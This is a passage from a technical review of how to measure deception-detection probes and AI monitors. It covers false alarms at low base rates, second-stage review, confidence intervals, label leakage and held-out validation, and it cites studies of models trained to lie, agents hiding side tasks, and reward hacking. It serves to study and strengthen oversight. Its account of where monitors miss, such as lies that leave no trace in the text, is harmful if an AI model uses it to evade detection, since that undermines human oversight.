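The best detector that Cooney and colleagues tested on models trained to lie was a language model that read those models' written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82. A detector with that score could have a 64% detection rate and no false positives, so every alarm would be correct. It could also have a 100% detection rate and a 36% false positive rate, so one alarm in 3,600 would be correct if the base rate of deception were 1 in 10,000. Balanced accuracy is reasonable for comparing detectors on the same test,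 but an operator can't work out from it how likely an alarm is to be correct.

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is a worse measure. On the example's traffic, a probe that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the invented probe.

### What a second check adds

The usual remedy for false alarms is to check each flagged conversation again with a different method. Suppose a language model reads the transcripts that the probe flags, detects 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If its errors are independent of the probe's, it confirms 72 of the 80 correct alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Of the remaining alarms, 42% are correct, and a human has 172 conversations to read instead of 10,079. However, the second check misses eight deceptive conversations that the probe caught, which lowers the whole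 system's detection rate from 80% to 72%.

Companies already follow probe alarms with further checks. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes a production system for blocking harmful requests in which a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage. The system refuses 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage clears about 99 of every 100 requests it receives. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence for the company's internal traffic. After the probes, a model reviews the case, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows before the case reaches human responders.

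Kramár and colleagues use a variant with two thresholds for their cyber-misuse probes. The system clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper threshold as attacks, and sends only the prompts in between to a Gemini model. One combination of probe and Gemini model made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The Gemini model doesn't check prompts above the upper threshold, so when attacks are rare that threshold needs a very low false-positive rate.

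### Why the two checks often fail together

The 42% figure holds only if the two checks' false alarms are independent, meaning the second check is no more likely to flag an honest conversation that the probe flagged than one the probe passed. This condition often fails because some honest conversations look suspicious to any detector. For example, a novelist's request for a con artist's dialogue might set off a deception probe and also mislead a language model reading the transcript.

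The Gemini results show how large the effect can be. On ordinary prompts, the false-positive rate was 0.7% for the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected and 0.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On harmless security questions that resemble attacks, the rates were 6.7% and 14.1%. If such questions made up 5% of honest traffic, each detector would have an overall false-positive rate of about 1%, as in the invented example. But a third of the probe's false alarms would come from that 5%, and Flash would wrongly confirm about 4.9% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%. The true share is probably higher still, because this calculation assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent within each kind of prompt, and they probably aren't.

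If the rate is 4.9% instead of 1%, about 490 false alarms remain after the second check in the invented example, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 42% to 13%.

There is some evidence that probes and text-based monitors make different mistakes. The production system described in *AI Safety at the Frontier* let fewer attacks through when it combined a probe with a separate classifier, whose errors were "somewhat uncorrelated" with the probe's. Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning miss. Both findings concern misses, but the proportion of alarms that are correct depends mainly on whether the detectors raise false alarms on the same cases.

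The developer therefore has to measure the second check's false-positive rate on the probe's own false alarms. The test in the example produced only ten of these. Even if the second check cleared all ten, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, in which case fewer than 3% of the final alarms would be correct. When deception is rare, the developer can easily collect more false alarms by running the probe on ordinary traffic, where nearly every alarm will be false, and having people carefully check a few hundred of the alarms.

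### Estimating the base rate from the alarms

All of these calculations need a base rate, and nobody knows how often deployed models deceive. It is tempting to work it out from the alarms themselves. If *a* is the share of all conversations that raise an alarm, then *a* = *dr* + *f*(1 − *r*), and solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the raw share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The correction works well when the condition is common and the test's error rates are well known.

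Suppose the invented probe raises an alarm on 1.05% of a month's conversations. The formula gives (0.0105 − 0.01) / 0.79, or about 6 deceptive conversations in 10,000. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal rates, and the developer estimated one of them, the false-positive rate, from only ten alarms. If the false-positive rate is really 0.9%, the estimate becomes 19 in 10,000. If it is 1.1%, the estimate becomes minus 6 in 10,000, which is impossible.

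Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the variance of the estimate. In the notation used here, with *n* monitored conversations, *m*₁ deceptive test cases and *m*₀ honest ones, it is

[ *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *r*²*d*(1 − *d*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *r*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ ] / (*d* − *f*)²

The first term reflects chance variation in the month's alarms. With a million conversations, it alone would give a standard error of 1.3 in 10,000. The second term, for the detection rate, adds almost nothing. The third, for the false-positive rate, alone gives a standard error of 40 in 10,000, more than six times the estimate. Only a larger set of honest test conversations can reduce this error, not a longer period of monitoring. Getting it down to 1 in 10,000 would take about 1.6 million such conversations.

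The same thing happens in medicine at much higher base rates. Edwards and colleagues apply the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test's validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from those 32 people.

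The formula also assumes that error rates are the same in use as in the test. If the invented probe's false-positive rate rose from 1% to between 2.0% and 3.6%, as the rates did in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the formula would estimate that 1.3% to 3.3% of conversations were deceptive even if none were.

An operator can better estimate the number of deceptive conversations by having people review the alarms. If they confirm 80 alarms in a month and the probe detects 80% of deception, there were about 100 deceptive conversations. The false-positive rate no longer enters the calculation, because the reviewers have removed the false alarms. An error in the detection rate still changes the estimate, but only proportionally. If the probe detects 40% of deception instead of 80%, the estimate doubles to about 200.

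To check the detection rate, the operator has to review conversations that raised no alarm. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), OpenAI sends the next layer of review a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. In the invented example, 5% would be about 49,500 conversations a month, and on average they would include one of the 20 that the probe missed.

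### How Google weighted the errors

A developer can also account for rarity when choosing the threshold. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks because attacks are very rare. They gave the smallest weight to false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks, since they were willing to accept a few.

These weights apply to rates, so what they imply for counts depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack. In a million prompts, one extra percentage point of false positives means 9,999 more false alarms, and ten extra points of misses means ten more missed attacks. Under the weights, these are equally bad, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, it would count as much as about 100. Readers therefore need to know the base rate to judge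 whether the weights are sensible.

Kramár and colleagues had first given misses a weight of 1, and changed it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. For the type of probe they selected, the change had these effects:

| Weight on misses | False positives on ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 16.7% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |

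If 1 ordinary prompt in 10,000 were a short attack, 3.8% of alarms would be correct with the first weighting and 1.3% with the second. The second weighting's threshold catches about eight more attacks in every hundred but more than triples the false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm.

### When mostly false alarms are acceptable

Defenders of sensitive probes reply that an alarm need not be treated as a verdict. In the invented example, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen conversations to find a deceptive one, but only about 126 flagged conversations. If an alarm leads only to a quick second look, a probe whose alarms are 99.2% false still makes the search about 80 times more efficient.

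In its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested language models as monitors of other models' transcripts. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of misbehaving runs at a 5% false-positive rate, and METR considered them useful where people have time to review some false alarms. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI also tunes its probes to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. Even the National Research Council accepted polygraph results as a trigger for further investigation, but it advised agencies that screened staff with the test to use them only for that purpose and only together with other information.

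This is a good reply as long as the alarm has no other consequence. The council recounts that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which in practice suspended the officers concerned, sometimes for years. A flagged conversation is easier to deal with than a flagged employee, but if the software blocks the user or stops the agent before anyone reviews the conversation, 125 of these interventions are wrong for every one that is right in the invented example.

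The reply also assumes that the second look can recognise deception, but some lies leave no trace in the text, like the false denials that Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe flagged. A reviewer who sees only the transcript will tend to dismiss correct alarms of this kind and record them as false. At the US Department of Energy, follow-up investigations almost always cleared employees who had failed a polygraph, unless they had confessed. Most of them were surely innocent, so this is unsurprising, but the result would be the same if the investigations couldn't find a spy. Reviewers need evidence beyond the transcript, such as logs of what an agent did.

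An operator who relies on cheap automated review should therefore report how many alarms to expect, what share of them would be correct at several plausible base rates, and what happens to a flagged conversation before anyone has reviewed it. The operator should also report what evidence the reviewers see, how often they wrongly confirm the probe's false alarms, and how much deception the whole system detects. The invented system would raise about 10,000 alarms a month. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, 170 to 560 of those alarms would reach a human, depending on how far the two checks share their errors. Reading them would take 14 to 47 hours at five minutes each, and the human would see 72 of the 100 deceptive conversations. If 1 in 100,000 is deceptive, the human would see about seven of the ten deceptive conversations, along with 100 to 490 false alarms.

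## How uncertain the measured error rates are

The invented probe's error rates come from 10 false alarms in 1,000 honest conversations and 80 detections in 100 deceptive ones. If the developer tested the same probe on new sets of conversations of the same size and kind, the counts might be 7 and 84, or 14 and 77. A confidence interval puts a range around each measured rate to allow for this variation. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals should contain the true rate.

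### Three ways to calculate an interval

The textbook interval for a rate *p̂* measured on *n* cases is

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

The Wald formula for a confidence interval assumes that the measured rate is normally distributed around the true one, and it estimates the spread from the measured rate. Both the assumption and the estimate are unreliable when the rate is near zero or the count is small. If a probe raises no false alarms in 1,000 conversations, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the probe were certain never to raise one. If it raises two, the lower limit is negative.

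The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. For ten alarms in 1,000, the upper limit is the true rate at which ten or fewer alarms would have a probability of only 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which ten or more would have that probability. The Wilson interval keeps the normal distribution but calculates the spread from each candidate for the true rate. A candidate *p* is in the interval if

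|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 false alarms in 1,000 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 2 false alarms in 1,000 | −0.08% to 0.48% | 0.05% to 0.73% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| 10 false alarms in 1,000 | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.83% |
| 80 detections in 100 | 72.2% to 87.8% | 71.1% to 86.7% | 70.8% to 87.3% |
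| 30 detections in 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.4% to 100% |

The invented probe's false-positive rate could therefore plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and its detection rate from 71% to 87%. With a million conversations a month, that range of false-positive rates would produce about 4,800 to 18,300 false alarms a month.

Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, advise against the textbook formula when *np̂*(1 − *p̂*) is below 5. The invented false-positive rate gives 9.9, which passes this check, but the formula is still unreliable there. If the true rate is 1%, the textbook interval contains it in only 92.7% of tests with 1,000 conversations. The whole interval falls below the true rate in 6.6% of tests, which makes the probe look better than it is, and above it in 0.7%.

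Language-model evaluations have the same problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which recalculates a score on many random resamples of the data, also fell short of 95%. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval wider than it needs to be. For a safety claim, an interval that is slightly too wide is better than one that is too narrow, and the Wilson and exact intervals in the table barely differ. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes a free library that calculates both from a table of individual results.

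### From error rates to the share of correct alarms

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 0.8% of the invented probe's alarms are correct. The simplest way to put a range around this figure is to combine the extremes of the two exact intervals. With 71% detection and 1.8% false positives, about 0.4% of alarms are correct, and with 87% detection and 0.5% false positives, 1.8% are.

This range is only rough, because the two error rates are unlikely to be both at their worst or both at their best. The developer can get a better range by simulation. Suppose the developer starts by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each rate. After the test, the detection rate follows a Beta(81, 21) distribution and the false-positive rate a Beta(11, 991) distribution, where the numbers are the counts in the table plus one. The developer draws 10,000 pairs of rates from these distributions, calculates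 the share of correct alarms for each pair and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining shares range from about 0.4% to 1.4%. Bowyer and colleagues use the same approach for other scores that are not simple averages.

Ying and colleagues give a formula that needs no simulation. It works with the logarithm of the odds that an alarm is correct, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1. With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-positive rate, and *n*₁ deceptive and *n*₀ honest test cases, the variance of that logarithm is

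(1 − *d*)/(*d* *n*₁) + (1 − *f*)/(*f* *n*₀)

For the invented probe this is 0.0025 + 0.099, which gives an interval of 0.43% to 1.5%. The false-positive rate contributes about 98% of the variance, so testing ten times as many deceptive conversations would leave the interval almost unchanged. Testing ten times as many honest ones would narrow it to 0.64% to 0.99%, and honest conversations are also much easier to collect.

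All of these intervals assume the base rate is known. If it were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the formula would give an interval of 4% to 13%, which doesn't overlap with the first one, so an interval is of little use without its base rate.

Accounting for the uncertainty in a false-positive rate can overturn a conclusion. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for Covid-19 antibodies, and 50 tests (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, they reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected, at least 50 times the official case count. But the test's false-positive rate was estimated from 2 errors in 401 people known to be uninfected. The exact interval for that rate is 0.06% to 1.8%, so false positives alone could account for all 50 positive tests. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of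 tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, carried the uncertainty in both error rates through to the result and found that the data were compatible with any infection rate from 0 to 1.8%.

The researchers later added more validation studies, 13 of false positives and 3 of detection. The error rates differed between studies by more than chance would explain, so it would have been wrong to simply pool them. Gelman and Carpenter let each study have its own error rates and estimated how much these vary. The interval for the infection rate then widened to between 0 and 16%, because three studies were too few to estimate how much the detection rate varies between settings. The interval shrank to between 0.1% and 2.1% only after they assumed that the detection rate varies little. A developer who has tested a deception probe on three kinds of lie has the same problem. However many lies each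 test set contains, the developer has only three detection rates from which to estimate how much detection varies between kinds.

### When there are few deceptive cases

The share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on false positives, but how far a developer can trust the absence of an alarm depends on the miss rate, which can be measured only on deceptive cases. The invented probe missed 20 of 100 such cases, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from 13% to 29%. Many published tests have fewer deceptive cases. Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for false task reports that detected 7 of 37 deceptive runs at its strictest threshold, which gives a Wilson interval of about 9% to 34% for its detection rate.

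Gao's main probe detected 2 of 38 positive cases in the test of planted instructions, which gives an exact interval of 0.6% to 18% for its detection rate. We can conclude from this that the probe misses most cases at that threshold, but we can't rank it against another monitor that detected one. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases before the test, and labelled the result as having insufficient support because it fell two short.

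A probe that makes no errors on a small test can still have a high error rate. The bound for zero false alarms also applies to misses, so a probe that catches all of 30 deceptive cases could have a miss rate as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit rises to 26% for ten cases and 63% for three. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the developer needs 59 independent deceptive cases with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

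Real examples of a model deceiving its developers on its own initiative are likely to be scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether a developer can train a probe on so few examples. One task was recognising spam emails. The other used MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK).

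The extra negative examples raised the AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK, averaged over the five types of probe with the highest AUROC. The detection rate at 1% false positives rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. Adding spam emails written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. But performance got worse when the artificial examples outnumbered the real ones by ten or twenty to one, apparently because the probes learned the language model's style. The benefit of extra negative examples also did not clearly carry over to spam text messages, where the same probes gained 0.012 in AUROC but lost 3.1 percentage points of detection.

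These results are encouraging for training, but they don't make a miss rate easier to establish. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure the improvement only because they had test sets in which half the examples were positive. A developer with ten confirmed cases of deception has no such test set. Training on all ten leaves none for testing. If the developer holds back five and the probe catches all of them, the result would still be consistent with a miss rate of 45%. Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation set for their main results, reasoning that a developer with a handful of examples could not spare any.

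Cross-validation makes slightly better use of the data. The developer trains ten probes, each on nine of the ten cases, and tests each on the case left out. But this still produces only ten results, and they come from ten slightly different probes instead of the final one. Adding artificial examples doesn't solve the problem, because the detection rate on invented deception may differ from the rate on real deception. The developer can therefore report a precise false-positive rate, measured on thousands of honest conversations, alongside a detection rate that is mostly guesswork.

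### When test cases resemble one another

Every interval so far assumes that the test cases are independent. Developers often generate test conversations from templates, changing the names, the subject or the wording, and a template that triggers the probe once will probably trigger it again. The loss of information depends on the number of conversations per template, *m*, and on the correlation ρ between the results of two conversations from the same template. The design effect,

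1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

is the factor by which the variance grows. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

Suppose the 1,000 honest conversations in the invented test came from 50 templates, with 20 conversations each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 1,000 conversations give as much information as about 345 independent ones. The Wilson interval for the false-positive rate widens from 0.5%–1.8% to 0.4%–2.7%. If ρ were 1, every conversation from a template would give the same result, and the test would give as much information as 50 independent conversations.

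Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on three benchmarks using models from Anthropic. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that assumes independence, a design effect of about 9.3. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats mathematics questions in several languages, and it was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The effect is hard to guess in advance, so the developer has to calculate it from the results.

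To do so, the developer takes each conversation's difference from the overall rate (0.99 for an alarm and −0.01 for silence, in the example), adds up the differences within each template, and squares each total. The clustered standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of conversations. If the ten false alarms came from ten different templates, the standard error is 0.28 percentage points, slightly less than the 0.31 obtained by assuming independence. If all ten came from one template, it is 0.99 points, almost as large as the false-positive rate itself, which is 1% in both cases. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. For a probe, the number of templates that produced the false alarms is just as informative.

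Resampling by cluster also gives intervals for quantities with no simple formula, such as the share of correct alarms. The developer draws 50 templates at random from the 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The sample includes all the conversations from each drawn template, honest and deceptive. From this sample, the developer recalculates the two error rates and, at an assumed base rate, the share of correct alarms. The developer repeats this a thousand or more times and takes the middle 95% of the results for each quantity as its interval. Drawing single conversations instead would break up the templates and make the intervals too narrow.

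Gao used this method, resampling whole medical specialties, to put intervals around the combined monitor's advantage over the text monitor in recognising high-stakes inputs. With false positives limited to 5%, the advantage was 26.5 percentage points, with an interval of 15.3 to 42.7. With a limit of 10%, the advantage was 7.6 points, with an interval of −1.9 to 22.1. The second interval includes zero, so that advantage could be due to chance.

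Cluster resampling gives an interval of zero width if the probe raised no false alarms, because every resample has none either. It also needs a reasonable number of clusters. In simulations of clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that textbook intervals were too narrow on small datasets, even with Miller's correction. Only a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should. For a probe tested on five or ten templates, it would be better to use that model or more templates.

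### Reporting the best of many probes

Developers usually train more than one probe. They may choose among dozens of layers, several ways of combining token scores, many random seeds (which set the starting values for training) and many thresholds. The best test score among these versions is usually partly due to luck.

Suppose a developer trains a probe on each of 40 layers and tests all 40 on 100 deceptive conversations. If every probe has a true detection rate of 80% and their results vary independently, the best one will typically detect about 88 of the conversations. In about 40% of such searches, the best probe detects 89 or more, and its 95% exact interval lies entirely above 80%. For a single probe chosen in advance, that would happen at most 2.5% of the time. In practice, probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so the best result overstates the probe's true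 detection rate by less, but still overstates it.

Choosing a threshold on the test data creates the same problem. A developer who tries several thresholds and reports the one with the best combination of error rates has fitted the threshold to that data, so neither error rate is a fair measurement.

The usual remedy is to make every choice on one set of data and measure the error rates on another. Kramár and colleagues did this for their cyber-misuse probes. They trained each type of probe with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on validation data, and reported its error on separate test data. Compared with using the seed that was average on the validation data, this selection lowered the test error by a mean of 0.8 percentage points across probe types and a median of 0.3. The type of probe mattered more, since the error was 6.4% for a simple linear probe and 2.5% for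 the best design. The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the selected one, but a developer could not have identified it without the test data, so reporting its error would have overstated the performance a developer could achieve.

They also checked whether the differences between types of probe would hold with a new set of seeds. They repeatedly resampled the 100 seeds of each type, picked the best on validation data each time and compared the test errors. The probe they selected beat simple linear probes in every resample. It beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, in 51% of resamples and a close variant of itself in 48%. With win rates this close to 50%, the test errors of these three probes (2.64%, 2.53% and 2.50%) don't reliably rank them.

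This comparison accounts for variation between seeds but not for variation from the choice of test cases. The error bars for probes in the same paper have the same limitation, while those for the Gemini models cover only the test cases, so the two can't be compared directly. The choice of test cases also affects the measured rates. The false-positive rates that Kramár and colleagues report for harmless multi-turn conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of 61 conversations. The selected probe's rate of 11.5% would then be 7 out of 61, with a Wilson interval of about 6% to 22%.

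If there is too little data for a separate test set, the developer can correct for the number of attempts. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by that number. With 40 probes, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.875% instead of 95%. The Wilson interval for 88 detections in 100 then becomes 74% to 95%, which includes the true rate in the example. The developer has to count every version they tried, including those that never appear in the paper.

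Holm's method is less strict and just as safe for comparisons. It starts from p-values, the probabilities of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if there were no real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false findings but limits their expected share, so it is better suited to screening layers for further tests than to certifying a final probe.

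Chandrahas applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to a published table of nine language models' scores on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, each about one percentage point, would have been statistically significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level but were not after the correction. Probe papers often rank several probes on a few hundred cases or fewer, which is far too few to detect gaps that small.

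Gao fixed the layer, the way of combining token scores and the threshold before looking at the AgentDojo test data, and did not switch to the version with the higher AUROC afterwards. But Gao did not correct the intervals for multiple comparisons, as the paper acknowledges. Each is a fair 95% interval for a comparison the reader chose beforehand. A reader who picks the most impressive difference from all the monitors, budgets and datasets should expect a new test to show a smaller one.

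## Held-out validation and the reliability of the labels

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. It assumes that the test conversations were new to the probe and that those labelled deceptive really were deceptive. If either assumption is false, testing more conversations of the same kind narrows the interval without correcting the error.

### Four uses of data

Training data determine the probe's weights. Selection data, often called validation data, help the developer choose between versions of the probe, such as those that read different layers. Threshold data, which need only honest cases, fix the threshold. Test data then measure the error rates of the finished probe. If a conversation serves two of these purposes, the measured error rates will usually be too low, because the developer has already tuned the probe to that conversation.

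For the AgentDojo test, Gao used 345 cases for training, 119 for setting the thresholds and 119 for testing, with no user task in more than one set. Gao ran the test once, kept the runs that failed for technical reasons and did not add cases when there were too few positive ones.

Hollinsworth and colleagues were less strict when they tested probes on AI agents that secretly pursued a side task. They set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on the harmless steps in the test itself. This compares detectors fairly, since all of them get the same advantage, but it can't show whether a threshold fixed beforehand would flag only 1% of harmless steps.

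A dataset's official training and test sets can share examples. Gao used a published dataset with such a split to predict refusals, and 207 of the 969 requests in the test set were also in the training set. Of those 207, 52 were among the requests Gao had set aside for the threshold. Gao therefore repeated the analysis on the 762 unseen requests. At the 5% budget, the monitor that combined text and activations detected 70.6% of refusals, compared with 71.9% on the full test set. Its advantage over the text monitor fell from 10.6 percentage points to 8.3 (interval 4.9 to 11.7).

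The overlap therefore didn't create the advantage, though it may have increased it. Gao's figures imply an advantage of about 19 points on the 207 repeated requests, but only 106 of these led to refusals, so the estimate is rough.

### What to hold out

Even after exact duplicates are removed, test data can be too similar to training data. If the developer of the invented probe randomly split conversations from 50 templates, every template would appear in both sets, and the probe could do well by learning the templates' quirks. To find out whether the probe works on other templates, the developer has to keep some templates out of training. The same reasoning applies to broader categories.

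| Held out of training | What a good test result supports |
|---|---|
| Individual examples | The probe works on new conversations from the same templates |
| Prompt templates | It works with unfamiliar wording |
| Topics | It works on unfamiliar subjects |
| Kinds of deception | It works on lies with a different motive or origin |
| Models | The method of training probes works on other models |

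*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, more than the training data, the layer or the method of combining token scores did. Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors on 20 system prompts and tested them on 128 others, with different trivia questions. This split guards against tuning to particular prompts, but system prompts induced all the lies in both sets.

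Some failures on unfamiliar wording are easy to fix. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes in style. Adding four writing styles to the training data made probes work on styles they had not been trained on.

Whether a model was instructed to lie can matter even more. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated lies that a model told under an added instruction from lies it told without one. The detectors' AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies but only 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous ones. Pooling the two kinds of lies can hide this gap. If nine in ten lies in a test are instructed, and a probe has an AUROC of 0.97 on those and 0.54 on the rest, its overall AUROC is 0.93.

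Holding out models works differently, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one model. Cooney and colleagues retrained their detectors for each model, so they tested the training method. The Apollo method's balanced accuracy on prompted lies ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 across models, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that the method will work on another.

When a probe fails on held-out data, the developer needs to know whether the activations lack the information or the probe uses the wrong part of them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* includes a useful comparison, an "upper-bound probe" trained on half of the new dataset and tested on the other half. If that probe succeeds where the original failed, the activations contain the information, but this does not show that anyone could have found the right direction without labelled lies from the new dataset.

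### When two explanations fit every case

Held-out data can't show what a probe measures if two explanations agree on every held-out case. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model is supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a developer trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the probe could be tracking either.

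With a rival, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to one. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000, so an auditor who concluded from the first probe that the model no longer represented the truth would be wrong.

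Jayabahu also compared two ally-trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The probes differed only in the version of the system prompt used in training. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, so the developer's usual check would not have distinguished them. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The game is very artificial. Answers are a single character, and the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt. That probe also had about twice as many training examples as the other, including labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. Still, the two probes on Llama show that a perfect score on held-out honest cases can be almost no evidence that a probe detects lying. A test needs cases in which lying occurs without the other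 features the probe is likely to have learned instead, or those features occur without lying.

### What a probe has to beat

The easiest comparison is with probes trained on shuffled labels. The developer randomly reassigns "honest" and "deceptive" among the training conversations, trains a new probe in the same way and scores the test conversations. Shuffled labels contain no information about deception, so the AUROC should be about 0.5 on average. Results on the training data are uninformative because, if each activation vector has 4,096 entries, a linear probe can almost always separate 1,100 conversations perfectly, whatever their labels.

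Repeating the label shuffle 1,000 times shows how well a probe can do by luck, provided the developer redoes any choice of layer each time. If all conversations from a template have the same label, the developer has to shuffle labels by template rather than by conversation. Doing better than luck is still weak evidence that a probe detects deception, because a probe that merely detected the word "lie" in the system prompt would do so too.

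A classifier that uses only the text is a harder test. On high-stakes inputs, Gao found that adding activations gained 26 points at the 5% budget over a text monitor that used simple features of the wording. For refusals, the text monitor also used three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, and the gain at 5% was the 10.6 points reported above. In AgentDojo, the text monitor again had such forecasts, and the combined monitor detected one fewer case than it did at the 5% budget and the same cases at 10%. The three tasks differ in other ways too, but a gain over a simple word-based classifier clearly doesn't establish a gain over a capable reader.

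Gao adds a theoretical point. For a fixed model, the activations *A* are completely determined by the text *O* that the model has processed. They can't contain information about an outcome *Y* that the full text lacks, which in the notation of information theory is

*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0

A text classifier with unlimited data and computing power could therefore always match a probe. The probe's practical advantage is its low cost.

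This argument doesn't apply when the auditor has to compare different models. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment, two models gave identical denials but only one was lying, so a classifier that isn't given the model's identity can only guess which denial is the lie.

Even so, a simple baseline did as well as their probes on models with hidden goals. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "No" and "Yes" as its next word. Across eight such models, this self-report had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for their most complex probe. The probes did better on agents with secret side tasks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe flagged more of the bad steps than self-report did. On the largest Qwen model, it also flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of them than a text monitor that could not see the agent's reasoning.

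Another baseline that takes little compute is a model's confidence in its own output, calculated from the probabilities of the words in its answer. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared it with probes for detecting hallucinations in answers to 500 trivia questions. Confidence had the higher AUROC on five of seven models, by 0.023 to 0.101, even though the researchers reported each probe at its best layer and token position. (The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, which doesn't match the paper's table.)

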